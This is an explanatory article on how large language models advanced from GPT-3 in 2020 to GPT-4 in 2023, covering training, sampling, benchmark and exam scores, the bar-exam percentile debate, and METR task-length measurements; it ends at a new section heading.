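# How fast large language models advanced from 2020 to 2023, and why commentary from 2020 went out of date

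## Language models in 2020 and what followed by 2023

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the end of the text, and predicting again. In May 2020 researchers at OpenAI described GPT-3, which had ten times as many adjustable numbers as any earlier model of its type, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). They reported strong results on some language tests and near-chance results on others. In March 2023, less than three years later, OpenAI released GPT-4. Over that period, language models went from weak to strong results on many school and professional tests, and from programs that continued whatever a user typed to assistants that carry out requests.

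How much did language models change between 2020 and 2023, and did the change come from larger models, more text, better training, or better ways of phrasing questions to them? Why did so much of what informed people wrote about these systems in 2020 go out of date so soon? These questions are easier to approach once we know how a language model processes a line of text.

### Training: predicting the next token

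Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random.

Training compares these probabilities with real text. Suppose a page contains the words "the cat sat on the mat", and that after "the cat sat on the" the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.1. The error on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Had the model given "mat" a probability of 0.5, the error would have been about 0.7. The average of these errors over a text of *N* tokens is the loss:

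L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position *t*. After each batch of text the training program works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and moves it slightly in that direction. Then it takes the next batch. Nobody labels the text or writes down any grammar. Facts about Australia get into the parameters only because they make it easier to predict what comes after "The capital of Australia is".

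Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the figure as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, so the two figures agree.

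### Sampling and temperature

A trained model yields a list of probabilities, and something still has to choose a token from it. Taking the most probable token every time tends to produce flat and repetitive prose. The usual procedure is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is

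pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 percent at 2. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token.

GPT-3 can respond to the same prompt (the text that a user puts in) sensibly on one run and with nonsense on the next, so any single transcript quoted in writing about GPT-3 is only one sample of its possible outputs. Brown and colleagues noted in their discussion of misuse that a disinformation bot that writes coherently 99 percent of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1 percent, which limits how far anybody can scale it up.

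### One prompt through GPT-3

A base model has been trained only to predict text. The GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2020 was a base model, and it often confused people who typed requests into it.

Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 received an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments: a child who ends up inside a tale about the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. GPT-3 computes which tokens are likely to follow the prompt. On the web, a bare instruction of this sort probably appears on a sheet of school exercises or a page of ideas for writers, where the next line is another exercise. The tokens that begin a new instruction therefore get a high probability, and sampling picks one of them.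 Once the text holds two instructions in a row, a third is even more likely. The output was a reasonable guess at how such a page continues, but it did not include the requested story.

Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation of the behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

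GPT-3 could sometimes do what the user wanted even when it first responded with something else. Another prompt from Ouyang and colleagues contains a short piece of code and a question about the purpose of a list in it. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, A to D, but on repeated runs it answered the question about half the time. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate a point, but they did not select among the outputs. Users also found that they could get answers by changing the format of the text. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter piece from the summer of 2020, describes the standard method, which was to write several questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", add a new question, and end with "A:" so that the most likely continuation was an answer.

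An assistant, by contrast, is a model trained further so that a reply is the likely continuation of a request, even without such staging. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 using human demonstrations and ratings, and it responded to the French prompt with a story about the frog.

### The design of GPT-3

GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2. Both are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws on information from earlier positions, and Brown and colleagues made one change to reduce the computation this step requires. GPT-3 differed mainly in scale. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Brown and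 colleagues also trained seven smaller models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens to isolate the effect of size.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in snapshots from 2016 to 2019. The researchers filtered it for quality, removed near-duplicates, and added more trusted collections: pages that people had linked to, two sets of books, and the English Wikipedia. They sampled some of these more often than their size warranted. During training, they used Wikipedia 3.4 times on average and less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

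GPT-3's context window, the text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. The prompt and the output share this window. Text outside it can affect the next token only through the model's parameters, which were set during training.

The paper's main claim concerns what one can do inside that window. Until then the normal way to apply a language model to a task was fine-tuning, that is, further training on thousands of solved examples of that one task, which changes the parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put everything into the prompt. They tested three settings:

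- **Zero-shot:** the prompt holds an instruction in plain language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** it holds an instruction and one solved example.
- **Few-shot:** it holds as many solved examples as fit, typically 10 to 100.

In one demonstration, the model received one example of a corrected sentence ("I eated the purple berries" changed to "I ate the purple berries") and then a series of other faulty sentences, most of which it corrected. It also changed "rent a house cheap" to "rent a house", which lost part of the meaning.

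The LAMBADA test, which asks for the last word of a passage, shows more exactly what the examples contribute. Nothing in the passage indicates to a language model that the word must be the last one, so it also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones first, and accuracy rose from 76 percent to 86. With only one solved exercise, accuracy was slightly lower than with none. The new format lowered the smallest model's accuracy even with several examples. On most tasks the gain from examples grew with the size of the model, and this finding made GPT-3 look like more than a bigger GPT-2.

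### The weaknesses its authors listed

The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", already made many of the critics' points in its section on limitations, which is franker than much of the later publicity. Over long passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, lost coherence, contradicted what it had written earlier, and occasionally added an irrelevant sentence. Brown and colleagues had noticed informally that it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Even with examples in the prompt, it did little better than chance at deciding whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, or whether one sentence implies another.

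"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, suggests a possible cause for the model's weak results on tasks that involve looking back and comparing two passages. GPT-3 processes text in one direction only, and these tasks may suit a network that works in both. The paper describes a two-way model of the same size, perhaps combined with few-shot prompting, as worth trying.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also describes limitations of the method itself, which would apply to any larger model built the same way. The training objective gives every token equal weight, so a comma counts as much as an important name. The paper suggests that a useful assistant may need to take actions towards a goal rather than only make predictions. A model trained on text alone has no contact with images or the physical world. The paper therefore says that scaling up pure prediction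 is likely to "hit limits", and it names some likely remedies: learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. OpenAI went on to do roughly this, which is a reason for caution in dividing the writers of 2020 into believers in scale and doubters.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, listed several limitations and open questions. GPT-3 needed far more training text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and it was expensive and inconvenient to run. Its decisions were hard to interpret, its confidence on unfamiliar inputs was not necessarily well calibrated, and it reproduced the prejudices of its training data. The paper left open whether the examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one from training. It suggested that the answer varies by task. Translation must be learned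 in training, while using an invented word in a sentence seems more likely to be learned from the prompt.

### Who could use GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters, so nobody outside the company could run the model on their own machines. Outsiders used it through an API, a service that receives a prompt over the internet and returns a continuation. OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June 2020 and gave three reasons for this arrangement: sales would pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model, and a company can cut off a customer who abuses a service but cannot recall a published model.

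OpenAI's API opened as a private beta, and anyone could apply for access. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Reddit, Quizlet, Replika and Casetext among the firms that had already tried it, along with researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The first wider round of invitations came in July. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020), described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants, whose stories, songs and web-page layouts then filled social media. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI reported that its separate programme for academics also had tens of thousands of applicants for a very limited number of places, and that it gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

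Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the waitlist began with the company's employees and so favoured people in their networks. Two prominent critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, complained in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for research access while letting the media in easily. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their test prompts for them. Researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met that October to discuss GPT-3, and Tamkin and colleagues still listed who should get access, and why, among the open questions.

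In 2020 a few companies, some invited developers and a handful of academics could put their own prompts to GPT-3, vary them, and run them again. Most other people who formed a view of it had only the paper and the transcripts that others had chosen to post. Because the output depends so much on chance and the wording of the prompt, this was weak evidence for admirers and sceptics alike.

The waitlist lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) opened the API to any developer in a supported country.

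### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

| Date | What appeared | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper (OpenAI) | 175 billion parameters; many tasks done from a few examples in the prompt |
| June–July 2020 | Private beta of the API (OpenAI) | First use of GPT-3 by approved outsiders |
| 2021 | Codex (OpenAI) | Turned descriptions in plain language into program code |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3 with further training on human demonstrations and ratings |
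| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Fewer parameters than GPT-3, far more training text, better results |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion parameters, about three times GPT-3 |
| June 2022 | Minerva (Google) | PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A conversational assistant that the public could use free of charge |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Took images as well as text; OpenAI did not disclose its size |

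The dates are those of publication or release. InstructGPT became the API's default model in January 2022, but OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) mentions that an earlier version had been available there since January 2021. People went on calling all of these models GPT-3. An article from mid-2021 on how "GPT-3" answered a question may therefore describe the base model of the 2020 paper or a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Unless the writer gave the exact model name, there is often no way to tell which.

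## How much scores rose between GPT-3 and GPT-4

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, published in September 2020. GPT-3 answered 43.9 percent of its questions correctly. In 2022, OpenAI released improved models descended from GPT-3, which it called GPT-3.5 and used for the first ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023. On other tests, GPT-4 scored between about 10 and 67 points higher than GPT-3. The published scores come from different teams, which did not always pose the questions in the same way, so differences in testing may account for part of a gain.

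### Six tests with scores for all three models

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions that students gathered from free websites, including practice questions for graduate school admission and the American medical licensing exam. One school mathematics question was how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. GPT-3 correctly chose 40, but it did badly on school mathematics overall.

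To test GPT-3, the researchers gave it up to five solved questions from the same subject, then a new question with its four options, then the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable letter as its answer.

The other five tests cover narrower skills:

- HellaSwag asks for the best of four endings to a short story or a set of instructions. Its makers chose wrong endings that fool language models but seldom fool people, who score 95.6 percent.
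- ARC-Challenge consists of science exam questions for children in grades 3 to 9. Its makers kept only the questions that simple search and word-counting programs got wrong. (It has nothing to do with the ARC-AGI puzzles of later years.)
- WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word refers to. A classic example of the type is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader must work out that "it" is the trophy.
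- DROP asks questions about a passage that require counting or arithmetic. Its F1 score gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.
- HumanEval asks for a short Python function that does what a description requires. A program then runs the function on test cases, so code that only looks right earns nothing.

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores in the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The GPT-3 scores come from Brown and colleagues, except those for MMLU (Hendrycks and colleagues) and HumanEval (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). The table also gives scores for the best fine-tuned system of 2020, which had usually been trained on examples from the test in question. All scores are percentages except those for DROP.

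| Test | Score from guessing | Best fine-tuned system, 2020 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 48.9 | 43.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 5 for all three |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 85.6 | 79.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 | Few-shot for GPT-3; 10 for the others |
| ARC-Challenge | About 25 | 78.5 | 51.5 | 85.2 | 96.3 | Few-shot for GPT-3; 25 for the others |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 84.6 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 | Few-shot for GPT-3; 5 for the others |
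| DROP (F1) | Near 0 | 89.1 | 36.5 | 64.1 | 80.9 | Few-shot for GPT-3; 3 for the others |
| HumanEval | 0 | None | 0 | 48.1 | 67.0 | None |

The largest gain was on HumanEval, where GPT-3 scored 0 percent and GPT-4 scored 67 percent. GPT-3 had seen little program code in training. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller GPT model, with 12 billion parameters, further on public code and called it Codex. It solved 28.8 percent of the problems at the first attempt, so OpenAI had a model with a fair score on this test by mid-2021. Comparing only GPT-3 with GPT-4 leaves out this step, which was the easiest part of the improvement.

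The column of fine-tuned systems shows that specialised models could already answer most of these questions correctly before GPT-4. On DROP, the specialised system from 2020 outscores GPT-4. On WinoGrande, GPT-4 leads its 2020 rival by only 2.9 points, and on HellaSwag, GPT-3.5 only matched a system from 2020. But each of those systems was trained for its particular test. GPT-4 took all six tests with at most 25 examples in its prompt, and the same model could also write a letter or explain a joke. Much of the progress between 2020 and 2023 consisted of one general model catching up with many specialised ones and then, on most tests, passing them.

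MMLU is the exception, because no model did well on it in 2020. The 48.9 percent in the table is UnifiedQA's score. UnifiedQA had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it beat GPT-3 after extra training on other question-answering tests. The rise on MMLU is 37.5 points when measured from UnifiedQA, the best model available at the time, rather than the 42.5 points measured from GPT-3.

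### How to read a gain on MMLU

Someone who knows nothing scores 25 percent on a test with four options. A raw score therefore flatters weak models, and there is a simple way to correct it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score *s* is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

Corrected for guessing, GPT-3 scored about 25 percent, GPT-3.5 scored 60 percent, and GPT-4 scored 82 percent. The raw score doubled between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the corrected score more than tripled. The correction assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses at random. Real models can often rule out one or two options, but the corrected score still gives a better idea of how low the starting point was. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's raw scores ranged from 69 percent on American foreign policy to 26 percent on college chemistry,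 which is about what random guessing among four options would get.

Near the top of the scale, it makes more sense to count errors, because the number of mistakes is what matters to someone who has to check every answer. GPT-3 got 56.1 percent of MMLU wrong, GPT-3.5 got 30.0 percent wrong and GPT-4 got 13.6 percent wrong. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was much larger in points (26.1 against 16.4), but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 cut errors by a larger factor (2.2 against 1.9). Scores rose by only 16 points on HellaSwag, compared with 42.5 on MMLU, yet GPT-4 made less than a quarter of GPT-3's mistakes on both tests.

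Hendrycks and colleagues also give two human reference points. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5 percent, so GPT-3 was already better than a random member of the public across the 57 subjects. The researchers estimate that experts, each tested in their own field, would score about 89.8 percent. They used the score of test takers at the 95th percentile where an exam board published one and made their own estimate where none did, so GPT-4's 3.4-point gap from expert level is approximate.

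The test also contains mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual recheck of 5,700 questions and estimates that 6.49 percent of the whole test is faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong, two options are correct, or the question makes no sense without a missing passage. More than half of the virology questions checked were faulty. These faults hardly affect the picture for GPT-3, which got 56 percent wrong mostly because it didn't know the answers, but they matter a good deal for GPT-4. If GPT-4 lost the mark on every faulty question, these would account for nearly half of its errors, and its error rate on the sound questions would be about a seventh of GPT-3's, rather than a quarter. That is an upper limit, since a model will sometimes match a wrong key by luck or because it has seen the question before. Still, faulty labels make the late gains look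 smaller than they were and make differences between models above 90 percent nearly meaningless.

Accuracy scores don't measure calibration, which also improved between GPT-3 and the base version of GPT-4. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 70 percent, it is right about 70 percent of the time. GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and that post-training made its calibration worse.

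### How the testers posed the questions

MMLU is also the cleanest comparison in the table, because both teams gave the model five examples and had it choose a letter. The methods differ on the other multiple-choice tests. Brown and colleagues attached each option in turn to the question, without showing GPT-3 the full list, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to that option. They took the most probable option as the answer, after adjusting for length or for how common the wording was regardless of the question. OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the options and asked for a letter.

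A model that scores the options one by one, without seeing them together, cannot compare them and may prefer an option because the phrase is familiar. This is probably a handicap on ARC-Challenge, where the wrong options are often sensible-sounding scientific terms. GPT-3's 51.5 percent there hardly changed with the number of examples (51.4 with none and 53.2 with one), so a lack of examples probably wasn't the problem. Some of the jump to 85.2 percent may come from the change of format, but it is hard to tell how much without testing GPT-3 in the letter format.

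Adding several examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score from 37.7 to 43.9 percent on MMLU, from 70.2 to 77.7 on WinoGrande, and from 23.6 to 36.5 on DROP, so the wording and layout of a prompt can change a score by roughly 6 to 13 points. A difference in prompting could account for the whole gain from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 on WinoGrande (3.9 points) or HellaSwag (6.2 points), but not for the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU (42.5 points) or DROP (44 points).

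### Test questions in the training data

Another common suspicion is that contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, raised the scores. All three models learned from large parts of the web, where many test questions appear. Brown and colleagues tried to remove every overlap between GPT-3's training text and its tests, but a bug in the filter left some in place, and training the model again would have cost too much. They then compared GPT-3's results with and without the overlapping questions and found little difference on most tests. OpenAI also checked each benchmark for GPT-4. It found portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in the training set and dropped that benchmark from its results.

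Judging by the dates, GPT-4's training data is more likely than GPT-3's to include MMLU. The web pages in GPT-3's training data all predate the test, although they may include the websites from which the students copied the questions. Most of GPT-4's training data runs up to September 2021, a year after the test and its answers went online.

The clearest case of overlap was deliberate. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, with separate problems for training and testing. GPT-3.5 scored 57.1 percent and GPT-4 scored 92.0 percent, but OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training text. GPT-4 had therefore practised on problems by the same writers in the same style, though not on the test problems themselves. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write out its steps before answering, and lists no such prompting for GPT-3.5. The 35-point gap thus reflects a better model,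 some practice, and a better prompt.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested directly for memorised answers, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write roughly a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. They kept the new problems private and ran many models on both sets. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models, including OpenAI's, did about equally well on both, which is good evidence that GPT-4 can solve school arithmetic problems it has never seen. The comparison does not show whether training on problems in this style raised a model's scores, because such training would help on both sets.

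### GPT-4 sits human exams

OpenAI also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of exams written for people, and these results did more than any benchmark to make GPT-4 famous. They don't include the base GPT-3 of 2020, so they cover only the last part of the period. The table shows a selection, with the percentage of human test takers who scored lower (the percentile) in brackets. AP exams are college-level exams taken in American schools and marked from 1 to 5.

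| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Quantitative, for graduate school | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
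| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP Chemistry | 2 (22nd–46th) | 4 (71st–88th) |
| AP Art History | 5 (86th–100th) | 5 (86th–100th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 12, school mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (4th–8th) | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) |
| AMC 10, for younger pupils | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
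| Codeforces, programming contests | Rating 260 (below 5th) | Rating 392 (below 5th) |

For multiple-choice questions, the testers put worked examples from a similar exam in the prompt, had the model write an explanation, and took its answer from the explanation. They bought or downloaded recent exams, tuned their method on one set, and ran the model once on a second set for the final score. If some of an exam's questions had appeared in the training data, they also scored the exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. RLHF seems to have had little effect on the exam scores, since the base GPT-4 did as well on average as the post-trained one on the multiple-choice questions.

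Part of the gain came from GPT-4's ability to take images as input. GPT-3.5 got only a line of text marking where each image should have been. When the testers withheld the images from GPT-4 as well, its GRE Quantitative score fell from about the 80th percentile to about the 62nd, but its AP Calculus score stayed the same.

GPT-4 did not improve on GPT-3.5 in AP Art History because GPT-3.5 already had the top mark. It also got the same marks as GPT-3.5 on the two AP English exams and GRE Writing, where human graders marked the essays, despite having room to improve. These marks are coarse, and OpenAI sampled each essay only once, with a prompt it had not tuned. Still, the lack of improvement on all three writing exams is notable for a system built to produce text, and it is odd given that essays made up half of the bar exam, on which GPT-4 did so well.

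GPT-4 scored 30 on the AMC 10, down from GPT-3.5's 36. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and a correct answer earns 6 points. GPT-4 therefore got five questions right, exactly the number expected from guessing, and GPT-3.5 got six. A blank answer earns 1.5 points, so leaving every question blank would have scored 37.5, more than either model. The drop from 36 to 30 is noise, and neither score shows any skill at the contest, even though GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT math.

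The Codeforces rating is also less reliable than it looks. OpenAI simulated ten contests with about six problems each, and in roughly half of the simulations the model solved nothing and was rated zero, which made its average very low. On its best single contest, GPT-4 reached about 1,300 and GPT-3.5 about 1,000. Results from LeetCode, a site with practice problems for programmers, give more detail and show that progress was large on problems that need a few steps but slight on those that need many. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, against 12 for GPT-3.5. It solved 21 of 80 medium ones, against 8, and 3 of 45 hard ones, against none.

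The report also compares the models outside of exams. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the API, sampled a reply from each model, and asked people which reply the user would have wanted, without telling them which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4's reply on 70.2 percent of prompts. The older model often handled everyday requests well enough that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile of law graduates was not visible.

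### The bar exam percentile

No result got more attention than GPT-4's on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Casetext, a legal technology company, ran the test with CodeX, a Stanford research centre. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that the organisers called it "a watershed moment" and put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of this percentile. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The researchers who ran the test mention the figure in a footnote to a draft of their paper, citing a chart from a recent exam. Martínez found that an Illinois chart for February 2019 fits, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

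February results are a poor basis for comparing GPT-4 with human candidates, because most people take the bar exam in July and most February candidates have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, for instance, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating the exam. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

Even the July group includes people retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers. No chart exists for them, so he assumed their scores follow a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half of the exam. He doubled that to get an average total of 287.6, because the essay half uses the same scale. He then worked out the curve's width from the pass mark and the pass rate in New York. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the estimated average, at about the 62nd percentile.

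Lawyers, of course, are people who passed. According to Martínez's curve, 31 of every 100 first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the remaining 69, another 31 score below GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile of those who qualify. (The abstract of the paper gives 48, but its tables give 45, and so does this arithmetic.)

GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice half of the exam than on the essays. Among first-time test takers, it is at about the 79th percentile in multiple choice and the 42nd in essays. Among those who passed, its essays are at the 15th. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of answers right, practically the same as the original 75.7. He is less confident about the essay score. Official graders are trained, use a detailed marking guide, and first grade a set of sample essays to agree on a standard. The original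 researchers were lawyers without that training. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland had published without marks, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The true essay score could be lower or higher than the reported 140 out of 200.

Martínez's last experiment suggests that test scores in general depend partly on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 percent when given full instructions and several worked examples. Those scores correspond to about the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test takers on this half of the exam. Temperature had no significant effect.

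According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. Their paper mainly compared GPT-4's score with the average candidate's, and he does not dispute the multiple-choice score. But he seems to be right about the percentile, because there is no good reason to rank GPT-4 against a group made up mostly of people who had failed. Even with his correction, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is very large. GPT-3.5's score of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers and fails in every state. GPT-4's 298 would pass, and it would still reach the usual passing score of 270 if strict graders took 28 points off its essays.

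### The length of tasks that models can finish

Exams consist of short questions with known answers, and a model that passes them might still be unable to do a small job. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses tests that are closer to real work. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and then ran models on the same tasks (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A typical one-minute task is looking up a simple fact in Wikipedia, a typical nine-minute task is finding and fixing an error in a simulation's input files, and the longest tasks take many hours.

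For each model they fitted a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers call it the 50 percent time horizon.

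*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, gives a time horizon of 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. The first estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which used more tasks and new testing software and lowered the GPT-4 estimate to 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts new results, uses this version.

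| Model | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The increase from 9 seconds to 3.5 minutes is a factor of about 24, or one doubling roughly every seven months over the 34 months between the two releases. On this scale, GPT-3 could finish one small step of a programmer's work, and GPT-4 could finish several in a row. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs of a later GPT-4 version and found that in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that had already failed. This helps explain why a model with such good exam results got stuck after a few minutes' worth of work.

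The early numbers are rough. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time of the study, so the researchers tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and gave them the original release dates. If these substitutes were better than the originals, the true growth was faster. The horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also depend heavily on 66 very short tasks that the researchers wrote so they could measure weak models at all. Models' success rates jump where these tasks end and the longer ones begin.

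GPT-4's estimated time horizon has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and the estimate fell by a third when METR changed the tasks and the software. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in the value for any one model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent shortens horizons by a factor of four to six. The tasks are all software and research tasks with automatic scoring. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects horizons for economically valuable work in general to range over several orders of magnitude, so the claim that GPT-4 could do three-minute tasks is true of this suite but not of office work in general.

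### The pace after 2023

Progress has been faster since GPT-4 than it was between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the earlier period felt fast. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The comparison combines two versions of the test, because METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the new tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected its values for recent models downward by up to 20 percent, which would lengthen the latest doubling times somewhat. Neither the change of test nor the correction has a large enough effect to make progress in the earlier years faster.

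Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar result using different data. It combines many benchmarks into one index, so when models reach a test's ceiling, a harder test can replace it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, it found that the best score on the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

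## Training compute, data and algorithms

OpenAI probably used about 60 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3. Over the same three years, researchers learned to get more out of each operation, with estimates of the gain ranging from about 4-fold to more than 100-fold. Scaling laws make both changes easier to judge. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training text or its compute. Developers also use them to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text, though the standard advice on how to do this was wrong for two years.

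### Counting the operations

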